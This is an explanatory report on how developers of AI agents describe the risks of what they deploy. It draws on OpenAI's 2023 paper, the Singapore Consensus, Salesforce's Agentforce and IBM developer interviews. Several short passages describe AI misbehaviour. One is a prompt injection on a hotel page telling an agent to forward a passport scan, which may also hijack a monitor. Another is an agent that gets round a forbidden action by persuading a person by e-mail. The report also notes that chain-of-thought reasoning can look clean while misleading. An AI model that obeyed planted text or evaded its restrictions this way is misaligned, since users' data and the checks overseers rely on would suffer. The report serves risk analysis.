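# How the developers of AI agents describe the risks of the systems they deploy

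## What AI agents are and where their developers' views are recorded

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is software that uses a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) to choose and carry out several steps towards a goal. It uses tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, date the marketing of agents as the next big step in AI to the end of 2024. The companies that sell agents also warn about them in safety documents, investor papers and interviews, and these warnings do not always match the marketing. How much a warning reveals about a company's handling of risk depends on who gave it, to whom, and what the company did next.

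A developer is anyone who builds agents or the models inside them, whether a large company or one programmer. Deployment means putting an agent to work on real systems, which may belong to customers or, in internal deployment, to the company that built the agent.

### How an agent books a trip

Suppose a user asks for a trip to Lisbon, arriving by 12 May, for under £500. A chatbot replies with text, perhaps a list of flights, and the user does the booking. An agent's model receives the same request along with a list of the tools its developer has connected: a flight search, the user's calendar, an e-mail account and a stored payment card. The model writes a short text instruction that names one tool and gives the details, such as a search for flights on 11 May. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model then writes the next instruction.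 This loop continues through the calendar, the airline's page and the payment until the model writes a closing message or the software stops it.

Permissions set the limits of this loop. They determine whether the agent may only read e-mail or also send it, how much it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. Human approval is a rule that the agent must ask a person before it takes a given action. It is one kind of risk control, which is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Other risk controls include spending caps and monitors that check the agent's steps. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person approving or checking each step.

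*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses much the same example, a language model that plans and books a holiday, to distinguish agents from systems such as image classifiers, which produce outputs without acting on the world. The distinction is less clear in practice. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, rank systems on five levels by how much of the program the model controls. On the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The trip-booking agent belongs on the fourth, where people define the available functions and the system controls which to use, when and how. On the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build such a system. They also found the word "agent" applied to systems ranging from single-exchange chat to multi-step customer support,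 so two companies that advertise "agents" may be selling systems with very different degrees of autonomy.

### Where it can fail

A chatbot's mistake usually does damage only if a person acts on it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts a chatbot, which may write malicious code that a human then runs, with an agent that can break into a website itself. In the Lisbon case, the user would have a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong date before paying, whereas an agent would already have paid.

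Some failures occur because a user's instructions never cover everything the user wants. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that the agent has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan.

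Errors also accumulate across steps. If a booking takes 20 steps and each one succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole booking succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Shavit and colleagues recommend testing an agent on each subtask separately, but they concede that an agent that does well on these tests may still fail to chain the subtasks together correctly.

Agents are also vulnerable to the material they work on. The model receives web pages and e-mails as text, just as it receives the user's request, so it can mistake text in a web page, e-mail or file for an instruction from the user. Text planted to cause this mistake is called a prompt injection. For example, a hotel's web page could contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to forward the guest's passport scan to a stranger. A chatbot that can browse may also be fooled, but it cannot send the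 scan without access to the user's e-mail. A monitor that checks the agent may not help, because the same text may hijack the monitor too, and the theft would then go unreported.

Even stopping an agent can cause trouble if it has paid for the flight but not yet reserved the hotel. An agent may also get round a restriction. Shavit and colleagues describe one that cannot take a forbidden action itself, so it e-mails a person and persuades them to take it. That would be misaligned behaviour, meaning action by a model that its developer or user did not intend and would not approve. Developers look for signs of it in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The OpenAI paper cautioned that models sometimes do not rely on this reasoning, so a chain of thought with no signs of misalignment can be falsely reassuring.

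All of these are product risks, or risks to the agent's performance, security, adoption or legal compliance. A societal risk is a harm to people or things other than the product and its customers. For example, if AI agents take over booking trips, human travel agents may lose their jobs even if the software has no bugs.

### From four characteristics to ten principles

Before agents were a mass-market product, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, tried to pin down what makes a system agentic. They treated agency as a matter of degree and named four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

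- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without a concrete account of how to do so. The user names Lisbon and a budget, and leaves the search to the agent.
- **Directness of impact:** the system's actions affect the world with no human in between, as when the payment goes straight through.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system acts as if it were built to achieve a quantifiable objective, such as the lowest fare.
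- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time. The choice of flight fixes the hotel nights.

Chan and colleagues argued against the view that the people who design an algorithm fully control its behaviour. But they also argued that calling a system agentic shifts no moral responsibility from humans to the system. They compared a developer to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

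In December 2023 OpenAI, a leading developer, followed with a paper on the risks of agents, which it and its rivals were still learning to build. Shavit and colleagues divided responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer (who connects the model to tools and runs the system) and the user. In the cheesecake case, each could have prevented the purchase, so each could blame the others. To address this, they proposed seven practices as a baseline for judging later who had fallen short.

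By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had set out a longer list, of ten principles, in a companion report on agents. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers for the project, which had more than 100 contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The companion report cites the OpenAI paper under least privilege, auditability and interruptibility, and the two lists overlap well beyond those three.

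| OpenAI practice, 2023 | Nearest Singapore principle, 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the agent suits the task | Validated deployment | Adds criteria for updating and withdrawing an agent |
| Constrain actions and require approval | Least privilege; human oversight | Permissions change with the task, and approval rules loosen as the agent proves reliable |
| Set cautious default behaviour | None | No separate principle |
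| Make the agent's activity legible | Legibility; auditability | Separates understanding a decision from reconstructing it |
| Monitor automatically | Runtime assurance | Also covers corrupted memory and drift from the behaviour that testers approved |
| Make actions attributable | Traceable identity | The agent carries credentials that show on whose behalf it acts |
| Keep the agent interruptible | Interruptibility | Puts more weight on reversing what the agent has done |
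| None | Adversarial resilience | Covers hijacking and attacks through tools and suppliers |
| None | Multi-agent stability | Covers failures that spread between agents |

The most telling gap in the 2023 list is protection against hijacking. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged leaving it out and predicted that hijacking would be a significant challenge requiring new practices. They also asked how to keep human approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". Casper and Mindermann note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Perplexity, an AI search company, have since told US standards officials that users who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny.

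The companion report calls its findings exploratory and takes much of its evidence from developers' own documents, so its examples more often show what companies say they do than what outsiders have confirmed. The main report argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. If that is right, the interesting question about a developer is often whether it acted on what it knew.

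### Five kinds of record

Sales and launch statements address customers, investors and the press, so developers have an incentive to overstate what the agent can do and play down what can go wrong. Launch material does include warnings, but these can also serve the developer. Telling users to supervise the agent shifts some of the blame for any failures onto them in advance, and describing a model as dangerously capable also promotes its abilities.

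Technical reports, which include research papers and system cards, have a more demanding audience of researchers, regulators and corporate buyers. A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a model or agent at release. These readers trust specific detail, and a false claim may embarrass the researchers who signed the report, so outright misstatement is risky. Leaving things out is easier, because the company chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish. OpenAI's 2023 paper was unusually frank about its gaps, though frankness was probably less risky when, according to the paper, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

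Securities filings include risk factors, which are statements of what could harm the company and its investors. In the United States, people who buy newly issued shares can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact, while listing a risk that never comes true does the company very little harm. Companies therefore list nearly everything, usually without saying how likely any of it is. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document that offers its shares to the public, is one of these filings. Because filings are written for investors, damage to outsiders tends to appear in them as a future lawsuit, a new regulation or a loss of reputation. Lying in testimony to lawmakers also carries legal penalties, but there companies are speaking to people who can regulate them. A company that fears regulation has reason to sound reassuring, while one that expects to cope with new rules better than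 its rivals has reason to sound alarmed.

In anonymous interviews and surveys, developers give their answers to researchers, who publish them without names. A developer can then admit a weakness without alarming customers or annoying a manager, which reduces the pressure to say nothing but does not remove it. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM and de-identified the recordings, but an internal committee had reviewed the study and the three people who coded the transcripts were IBM employees. Readers also cannot check an unnamed developer's account against the product.

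Leaks, resignations and remarks to reporters are the least orderly record. Staff write internal messages for colleagues, so a leaked message may be blunter than anything the company would publish, but the leaker chose which message to share. Someone who resigns in protest can speak more freely, but may also want to justify the decision by describing the danger in strong terms. Those who stay have salaries, shares and confidentiality agreements to think about, and most of them say nothing in public. A few public resignations are therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the staff believe.

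### What developers say and what they do

A developer's stated view of a risk is what it says or writes about it, and its conduct is what it releases, delays, restricts or pays for. Conduct is most informative when it loses the developer money, time or capability, because a company that privately thinks a risk is trivial has much less reason to accept such a loss than a company that is worried about it. Both companies can publish a grave warning equally easily, so the warning alone does little to distinguish them.

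According to Shavit and colleagues, the cost of running an agent may double if the model that runs it also checks everything it writes, and the cost rises further if the monitor produces its own chain of thought. They expected competition to push companies to cut monitoring so that they could undercut each other on price. Banning actions makes an agent less useful, and requiring frequent approvals slows it down. A developer that keeps these controls on for paying customers therefore accepts higher running costs and a slower, less useful product. The research grants of $10,000 to $100,000 that OpenAI announced alongside the paper also cost money, but they did not change its products.

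Even when a developer takes a step that hurts its business, its motive may be unclear. It may delay a release to hide that the product does not work yet, or limit access to save scarce computing power. A developer can also be sincerely worried about a product and release it without taking any such step. Shavit and colleagues imagine software firms whose coding agents write code quickly but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. Each firm would rather go slowly, but it suspects that a competitor has already dropped human supervision, so it does the same, and all of them end up open to attack.

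## How executives sell agents: the promise of digital workers

Between September 2024 and January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who head their companies, began to describe agents as a new kind of employee. OpenAI sells the models inside many agents, and Nvidia makes the chips those models run on. Salesforce sells software for managing customers and, since late 2024, agents that answer those customers. All three would profit if other companies bought agents early.

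The best-known forecast comes from Altman's *Reflections* (2025), a January post on his personal blog. He wrote that the first agents "may" start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and have a real effect on what companies produce. He committed to very little by writing "may" and referring only to the first agents. He also argued that gradual release is the best way to make AI safe, because society gets time to adapt and developers learn from experience. On that view, selling agents early is a safety measure. The argument favors the commercial interests of a company that sells agents, though it could still be true.

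Huang hedged less when he opened the CES trade show in Las Vegas that month. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that "AI agents are the new digital workforce", and TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the 'agentic AI' era* (2025) reported that he called them a "multitrillion-dollar opportunity". NVIDIA (2025) used its account of the keynote to promote ready-made templates for building agents. His most quoted line was that every company's IT department would become "the HR department of AI agents". Morse (2025), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says that IT will 'become the HR of AI agents'*, took him to mean that IT staff would teach agents the company's vocabulary and control their behavior.

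Benioff used the term "digital labor". In an interview at Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders, he said today's chief executives are probably the last to manage "a workforce of only human beings" (Axios, *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he repeated the point on a panel there, speaking of managing "not only human workers but also digital workers".

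### The business case in three premises

None of the three men set out a formal argument, but their pitches depend on the same premises:

1. Agents can complete long tasks without a person directing each step.
2. Building, running and supervising agents costs less than paying people to do the same work.
3. A company that waits will lose ground to competitors that do not.

If all three hold, a company should deploy agents now. The fullest version of this argument is *How new digital workers will lead to an unlimited age* (Benioff, 2024), an essay in TIME, a magazine Benioff owns. It describes an imaginary retailer whose agents answer customers, watch stock levels, reorder goods and arrange shipping, "all without human intervention". Benioff also argued that output grows when the labour force grows or when each worker produces more, and since the labour force is stagnating in many countries,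 growth will have to come from productivity. That may be a good reason for a government to welcome agents, but it doesn't show that any particular company will save money by buying them.

In the essay, Benioff also conceded that some jobs would disappear, and warned that autonomous AI without proper oversight might put profit ahead of safety or discriminate against certain groups. He expected new jobs to outnumber the lost ones, citing the rise in American employment from 43 million in 1950 to over 152 million in 2020. He acknowledged that several factors caused the rise (population growth is an obvious one), and the total doesn't show what happened to the people whose jobs went. He proposed education, and guardrails that businesses, governments, nonprofits and universities would create together. He did not name anything that Salesforce would stop its own agents from doing.

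### Agentforce from launch to late 2026

Salesforce had announced its agent product, Agentforce, two months earlier, at prices starting at $2 a conversation. In the launch release, Salesforce (2024) promised a "limitless digital workforce" that would make plans and carry them out "without requiring human intervention". Benioff set a target of one billion agents by the end of 2025. Salesforce also said that agents would operate within guardrails that each customer set, and could hand a conversation to a person "when desired". The only measured result came from the publisher Wiley, which reported over 40% more resolved cases in a pilot than with its old chatbot. The restaurant-booking company OpenTable and the retailer Saks spoke only of the product's "potential".

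Salesforce worded its promotion less carefully when Agentforce went on sale that October. In a release reprinted in SalesTechStar's *Salesforce's Agentforce Is Here*, Salesforce described the tool customers use to write guardrails, then shortly afterward offered a workforce that "operates without constraints", presumably meaning constraints on capacity.

Salesforce also used Agentforce on its own support site. In January 2025 Benioff told Axios that the agents had left his support staff with less to do, and that he was considering how to "redeploy" them into sales. In late August he said on a podcast that he had cut the support department from 9,000 people to about 5,000, "because I need less heads". By then agents had handled 1.5 million customer conversations and people roughly as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores, according to *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer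 Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025). Salesforce then told journalists that it had moved hundreds of the roughly 4,000 affected staff into other jobs. A former employee accused Benioff of lying and called the company's AI "not ready for primetime".

Benioff's figures don't fully explain the cuts. While the department still had 9,000 people, he told Cloud Wars that it received 36,000 calls a week and that agents had gone from handling 26,000 of them to 31,000. Even without agents, that is only four calls a week for each employee, and the extra calls agents handled come to about half a call each. Either calls were a small part of the department's work or the numbers measure something narrower than they appear to. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, on a venture-capital firm's site, suggested pressure from activist shareholders as another possible motive, and an executive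 who sells agents has an obvious reason to credit them with a cut that investors wanted anyway.

Sales were growing quickly by the end of the year. Salesforce (2025) reported more than 18,500 Agentforce deals, of which just over 9,500 were paid, and annual recurring revenue above half a billion dollars. The company seems to have stopped citing Benioff's figure of a billion agents, which would have meant about 54,000 for each of 18,500 customers. In its year-end post, it reported the number of customers and the volume of text its models had processed, but not the number of agents.

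In December 2025 The Information reported, under a headline about executives' declining trust in language models, that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on those models. The most quoted remark came from Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes her as speaking of "more confidence in LLMs a year ago", while Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* has "more trust in the LLM a year ago". According to The Decoder, her reasons were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Salesforce was also struggling with "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task after a user asks a distracting question.

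The remedy was to let fixed rules handle the steps where mistakes matter. Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after a purchase, and the shop's limit is 30. If the language model runs the whole process, it reads the returns policy as text and decides, and a persistent customer might persuade it to approve the refund. Under the hybrid design, which Salesforce builds with a feature called Agent Script, the model identifies the request as a refund and finds the order. Ordinary code then compares the dates and rejects the request, and the model only writes the refusal. Engineers call such code deterministic because the same input always produces the same action.

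Salesforce denied that this was a retreat. Its *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) described fixed rules as "a step forward" for AI and conceded that language models alone could not turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan that the company had said "from the start" that a model alone was not enough. The launch release partly supports this, since it described guardrails, customer data and existing automations as parts of the product. But in the same release Salesforce promised "precise, factually accurate results" from agents that customers could set up in minutes. Thattai now admitted that models' reasoning could become inconsistent as workflows grew more complex. In financial services or healthcare, he said, "90% consistency is not okay". One of his examples was the recruiter Adecco, which Benioff had used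 in his 2024 essay to show what digital labour could do. Adecco's agents must follow the screening procedure exactly.

Some observers thought the critics had overreacted. *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, a commentary on the affair, mocked the idea that Benioff had surrendered to a flowchart. A company can learn where a tool fails and still believe in the tool. Salesforce also had a commercial reason to be candid, because it sells the data systems and workflow software that it says make language models dependable. The admission is believable, but it required little sacrifice, since it dealt with a product risk in a way that helped to sell more of the product. Salesforce's visible response to the societal risk in Benioff's essay, the loss of jobs, was to move hundreds of people to other posts.

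Customers kept buying Agentforce in 2026. In February Salesforce (2026) put the product's annual recurring revenue at $800 million, up 169% in a year, with more than 29,000 deals. That was equal to about 2% of the company's annual revenue of $41.5 billion. Salesforce also introduced the "agentic work unit", which counts the tasks that agents complete. Agents had completed 2.4 billion by then and 15.2 billion by the end of October, according to Salesforce's results for that quarter (2026), though the later total includes two newly added agents, Fin and Qualified. Benioff said bookings for AI products had risen 180% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *What Salesforce (CRM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. These figures measure sales and use but don't include an error rate, which a bank or hospital would most want to know after reading Thattai's interview.

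### How well the premises held

The claim that agents can carry out long tasks alone proved least accurate in 2025. A year after Altman's forecast, Newport revisited it in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, along with a prediction by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, that ChatGPT would start filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Altman could reply that he had only predicted the first such agents, and that a company which hands half its support conversations to software has been materially changed. But support conversations are mostly short, and Salesforce's trouble came with longer procedures. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Heads of AI companies seldom gain from admitting slow progress, although doing so can also excuse a late product.

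An accuracy rate that sounds high may still be a problem at scale. Morgan recalled that Benioff had put the accuracy of Salesforce's agents at around 93%. If that rate applied to the 1.5 million support conversations, about 105,000 of them contained a mistake. How much this matters depends on the mistake, since a wrong payment may do far more harm than a clumsy answer about a password.

Agents look much cheaper than staff before the cost of supervision is included. At the launch price, 1.5 million conversations would cost a customer $3 million before discounts, far less than the wages of 4,000 people. But according to Benioff, as Shein (2025) reported in *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*, support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year, while headcount fell by about 44%. Part of the gap may be timing, since staff who left in the summer drew salaries in the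 spring, and the company still pays redeployed staff. Some of it could be the expense of running and checking the agents. Salesforce's figures do not separate these factors, so they support the claim that agents saved it money but do not show how much supervision reduced the savings.

The fear of falling behind has the least evidence for it. Benioff told analysts that competitors might struggle to match Salesforce because of their slower timing and their fear, but that gives customers little reason to hurry. ServiceNow, a competitor, kept its headcount steady while its agents handled 75% of support queries, according to Charlie Mitchell. Moving early seems to have been worse than waiting for the payments company Klarna. Mitchell recalled reports that it had relied too heavily on AI customer service and then brought in staff from marketing, engineering and legal to answer the phone.

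### What buyers feared

Most corporate buyers were moving slowly. Dev Rishi, who runs the AI business of the security company Rubrik, met executives from 180 companies over four months of 2025 and described his findings at a Fortune conference in December. About half of the companies were building prototypes, 25% were trying to turn prototypes into working systems, 13% were spreading agents across the company, and 12% had not started. None had reached what he called autonomous AI, as Gerut (2025) reported in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap*.

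Rishi named security and governance as the main obstacle, especially when a company wanted agents to act as well as look things up. Rubrik sells security, so he had a reason to say this, but the buyers on the same panel described the problem in much the same way. Kathleen Peters, chief innovation officer at the credit-data company Experian, said that companies did not fully understand what would happen when an agent overstepped its guardrails, or what they could fall back on. She expected agents to "go rogue in unexpected ways" and regulation to follow. Chandhu Nair of the home-improvement chain Lowe's compared deploying agents to hiring many people "without an HR function", and said it was hard to trace who was responsible if one of them did something wrong.

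These cautious buyers still wanted the help that Benioff advertised, but from agents with less independence. Lowe's had given each of its 250,000 store associates an agent that knows the products, and Nair reported a tangible return. The associate still decides what to tell the customer, so an error by the agent is much like a chatbot's. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, was waiting to see what its software suppliers would build, and insisted that doctors validate everything before any action. Rakesh Jain, who directs its cloud and AI engineering, compared a corrupted agent to an autoimmune disease, because in both cases the threat comes from a trusted part of the system.

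### The argument against full autonomy

Earlier in 2025, Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, who build AI themselves, had objected to that independence on principle, arguing that risk to people rises as users cede control. Their scale places routers and tool-calling systems between the simple processor at the bottom and the multi-step agent near the top. A router chooses which of several human-written paths a program takes. A tool-calling system also chooses which function to run and what details to give it. Salesforce's fixed rules make the sensitive part of a task work more like a router.

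Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these by the value at stake, such as accuracy or safety, and asked how greater autonomy would affect each value. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, while others grow as autonomy increases. An inaccurate model that can only call tools picks the wrong tool. If it controls many steps, it builds later steps on the mistake. If it writes and runs its own code, there is no fixed limit on the mistake's consequences. Sometimes the benefit grows too, because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can help more, but it also replaces more workers.

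Vendors, including Salesforce, promoted agents as more consistent than people, who have moods and get hungry. Mitchell and colleagues knew of no rigorous work on whether agents are consistent, and pointed to evidence that the language models inside them are not. By the end of the year, Salesforce's executives were saying something similar.

Their case for a ban is weaker than their case for caution. They classified claims and reasoned about them, but did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible but untested. Even if risk always rises with autonomy, benefits may rise faster for some tasks, and they would need a reason to think otherwise to justify a ban. Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee safety either, because people can start approving actions without checking them.

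They also define full autonomy inconsistently. Their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, but their text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code inside a sealed test computer fits only the first description. It may be far less dangerous than a multi-step agent that writes no code but can use a company's payment card, so a buyer needs to know what an agent can access as well as how much of the program it controls.

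## What 35 developers at IBM said about the risks of their own agents

The engineers who decide what an agent can access rarely speak in public. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 of them at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*, published in June 2026. In *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI*, IBM warns its customers that adding agents amplifies the risks of generative AI. The interviews are more specific because each participant discussed one product, what could go wrong with it and what the team had done about it.

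### How the interviews worked

Fourteen of the 35 developers built agents for customer support or IT departments. The others worked on agents for corporate services, sales, banking, law, government, healthcare, research and software development. In a questionnaire before the interview, each participant picked three of eight principles, such as fairness or accountability. The researchers had listed 22 risks under these principles, and each participant chose five that applied to their own agent to discuss in the interview. Participants were choosing from risks their employer had already identified, because the list came from IBM's own catalogue of AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue, which two of the interview researchers had helped to write.

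The interview lasted about an hour. Participants ranked their five risks by importance "for this particular AI agent" and explained their top and bottom choices. Each then chose a risk they had tried to reduce and worked through it using bow-tie analysis, a diagram-based method that companies in other safety-critical industries use to examine their controls. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommended the method to developers of advanced AI because it is simple and concentrates on controls.

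Suppose the risk is that a sales agent sends a client's confidential figures to an outside search engine. That event goes in the middle of the diagram, at the knot of the bow tie, and its causes go on the left. The agent can read the sales database and search the web, so it might copy confidential figures into a search. A web page might also contain a prompt injection that tells it to do so.

Preventive controls go between the causes and the event. One participant, P20, described a rule that forbids the agent from using a confidential database together with a search engine that isn't approved to receive the data. A filter on incoming web text would address the prompt injection.

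The consequences go on the right. The client's figures are now on another company's computers, the client may cancel its contract, and a regulator may impose a fine. Protective controls go between the event and these consequences. If the developer replaces client names with dummy names before any text leaves the company, the leaked figures are harder to connect to anyone. A log of every search lets the company tell the client exactly what data left and when.

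Fuller versions of the diagram include the conditions that would make a control fail. P20's rule, for example, would fail if a colleague connected a second search engine and forgot to add it to the list. Koessler and Schuett also warn that the method assumes a linear path from cause to consequence and ignores interactions between causes. This is a weakness for agents, because one mistake can lead to others. The method can still handle very large risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) puts people losing control of a powerful agent in the middle of the same diagram, where the IBM developers mostly put something that could soon go wrong with their product.

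The 35 developers may not be typical. They all worked for one company, and developers at a start-up that makes consumer apps may worry about other things. Lee and colleagues also recruited people with experience of handling risk, who probably think about it more than most developers do. IBM employees sorted the transcripts into themes, and the information about controls comes from the participants themselves. Engineers have an obvious reason to say a safeguard works but much less reason to invent a weakness in it, so their admissions of failure are more believable than their accounts of good practice.

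### What the developers worried about

The most common worry was model inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards, 14 about leaks of personal or company data, and ten about attacks on the tools and databases that an agent relies on. Eight feared that an agent would break the policies its developers had given it, and eight said it was hard to decide who was responsible for an agent's actions.

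These figures count the people who brought up a subject in conversation, so they are a poor measure of how common or serious a problem is. Only three raised unauthorised use, for example, but one of them, P2, had found in testing that an attacker could take over the agent and then the whole system it ran on.

Lee and colleagues found that the participants' worries were closely tied to the features that make a product an agent, such as autonomy and tool use. P29, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against prompt injection at "every step". P16 cared about traceability for commercial reasons, because clients in regulated industries wanted a record of everything the agent did and the data behind it.

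Nine participants said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or experienced people to consult. P30 spoke of having "zero resources available". This is odd, because IBM had its own risk catalogue and its AI Ethics Board had published a paper on the risks of agents (*KI-Agenten*, 2025, in the German edition). Lee and colleagues accept that some resources exist. A general list of dangers may be little help to someone deciding whether a particular agent should have access to a particular database.

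Hype made it harder for product teams to decide which risks to address. Eight participants described agents as a speculative and contested idea within their teams, which first had to work out what agents could realistically do.

### How errors compound

Seven participants raised compounding errors, where a mistake in one part of an agent causes problems in later parts. Four added that delays accumulate in the same way. P25, who had built a system of several agents, saw each additional agent as another point of failure.

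An agent that gets each independent step right 95% of the time completes 10 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 20 steps about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how many steps an agent can manage. The number is ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of each step and *s* is the success rate the developer will accept. An agent that is 95% accurate on each step falls to a 50% chance of success after about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, it takes about 69. Raising accuracy by four percentage points therefore lets the agent take on tasks about five times as long, which is one reason a developer might reasonably hope that a better model will solve the problem.

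The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out the consequences of a constant failure rate but did not claim that the rate was exactly constant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes independent compounding as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law.

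Agents sometimes do much better than the formula predicts. For *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) built simulated business systems in which agents had to do jobs such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of the jobs when it did them separately. The formula then predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20 jobs, but the actual rate was 72.7%.

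Some of this gap comes from the marking, because the test checked only the last job and the earlier jobs its result depended on. But an agent that can handle the early jobs in a system can usually handle the later ones too, so failures tend to cluster in particular systems instead of occurring at random across jobs. Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells software for this kind of work. The 72.7% figure comes from only 11 simulated systems, so the plausible range is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, but even its lower end is above the prediction.

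Independence can also fail because one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, asked them to keep a running total as the words came in, and planted wrong answers in the record of their earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The effect was much weaker in models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, so it may be a smaller problem for newer agents. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

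According to *The Horizon Gap*, long tasks tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. Developers who look only at the average success rate could miss a small number of disasters they should prepare for.

Checking each step and retrying failures can considerably raise an agent's chance of completing a task. P9 built an IT agent that checked whether an alert had cleared and tried again if it had not. If such a check catches four out of five failed steps, and one retry succeeds 95% of the time, each step's success rate rises from 95% to about 98.8%. The chance of completing 20 steps then rises from 36% to about 79%. Checking a legal opinion is much harder than seeing whether an alert has cleared. P15, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, said there was almost no way to tell whether its output was correct.

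### What moved a risk up or down the list

Fourteen participants judged a risk by its effect on how well the agent did its task, and 13 by its effect on whether people would use the agent. Twelve considered how badly the agent could fail after release, 11 considered regulation, and nine considered clients' wishes or business priorities. P1 counted redundant actions among the worst risks because an agent that keeps repeating itself frustrates its users.

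They also described what stopped them from dealing with risks. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work, which continues after release because controls need updating as attackers invent new prompt injections. Fifteen said that some risks were other teams' responsibility. Twelve said that controls would make the agent perform worse, ten had more pressing business priorities, and nine were short of time. Six mentioned the time and money that extra checks require.

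A high rank does not necessarily mean a developer thought the risk was large. P32 prioritized leaks of proprietary data partly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. P12 ranked invented tool calls last, saying the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", at least with larger models. Participants ranked the risk they thought remained after their existing controls, so overconfidence in a control would lower a risk's rank.

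Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product risks ahead of societal risks such as job losses. The principles that participants chose support this conclusion. By a count of their published choices, 24 of the 35 picked performance and testing, 20 transparency, 19 reliability and safety, 18 privacy and security, and 17 accountability. Only three picked human, social and environmental wellbeing, two picked fairness, and two picked human-centred values.

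The rankings are weaker evidence. Participants ranked only risks that belonged to their three principles, so in effect only three of the 35 could have ranked job losses. The other 32 had left the subject out before the ranking began. Of the three, only a developer of a customer-support agent ranked job losses, putting them fourth out of five. The researchers had also asked about importance for one particular agent, which makes it natural to think about that agent's users and buyers. One participant, P17, who worked in healthcare, did rank a societal risk first, choosing the effect of agents on people's ability to think and act for themselves.

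Job loss is also hard to fit into a bow-tie analysis, which puts an unwanted event in the middle. A customer may buy a support agent because it wants to employ fewer people, as Salesforce did when it cut its own support department. Any control that prevented the job losses would also remove the customer's reason for buying the agent. An engineer could still raise the issue, but it would have to be with someone who decides what the company sells.

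Lee and colleagues argue that companies look for risks by asking what could spoil the product, which leaves few opportunities for societal harms to come up. They do not claim that the developers were unaware of these harms. They contrast the developers' answers with a 2023 survey by Kelley and colleagues, in which about 10,000 people in ten countries ranked jobs and privacy among their top concerns about AI. Their case is stronger because they recruited developers with more experience of handling risk, and those with less seem unlikely to pay more attention to societal harms.

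### Data leaks and end-user privacy

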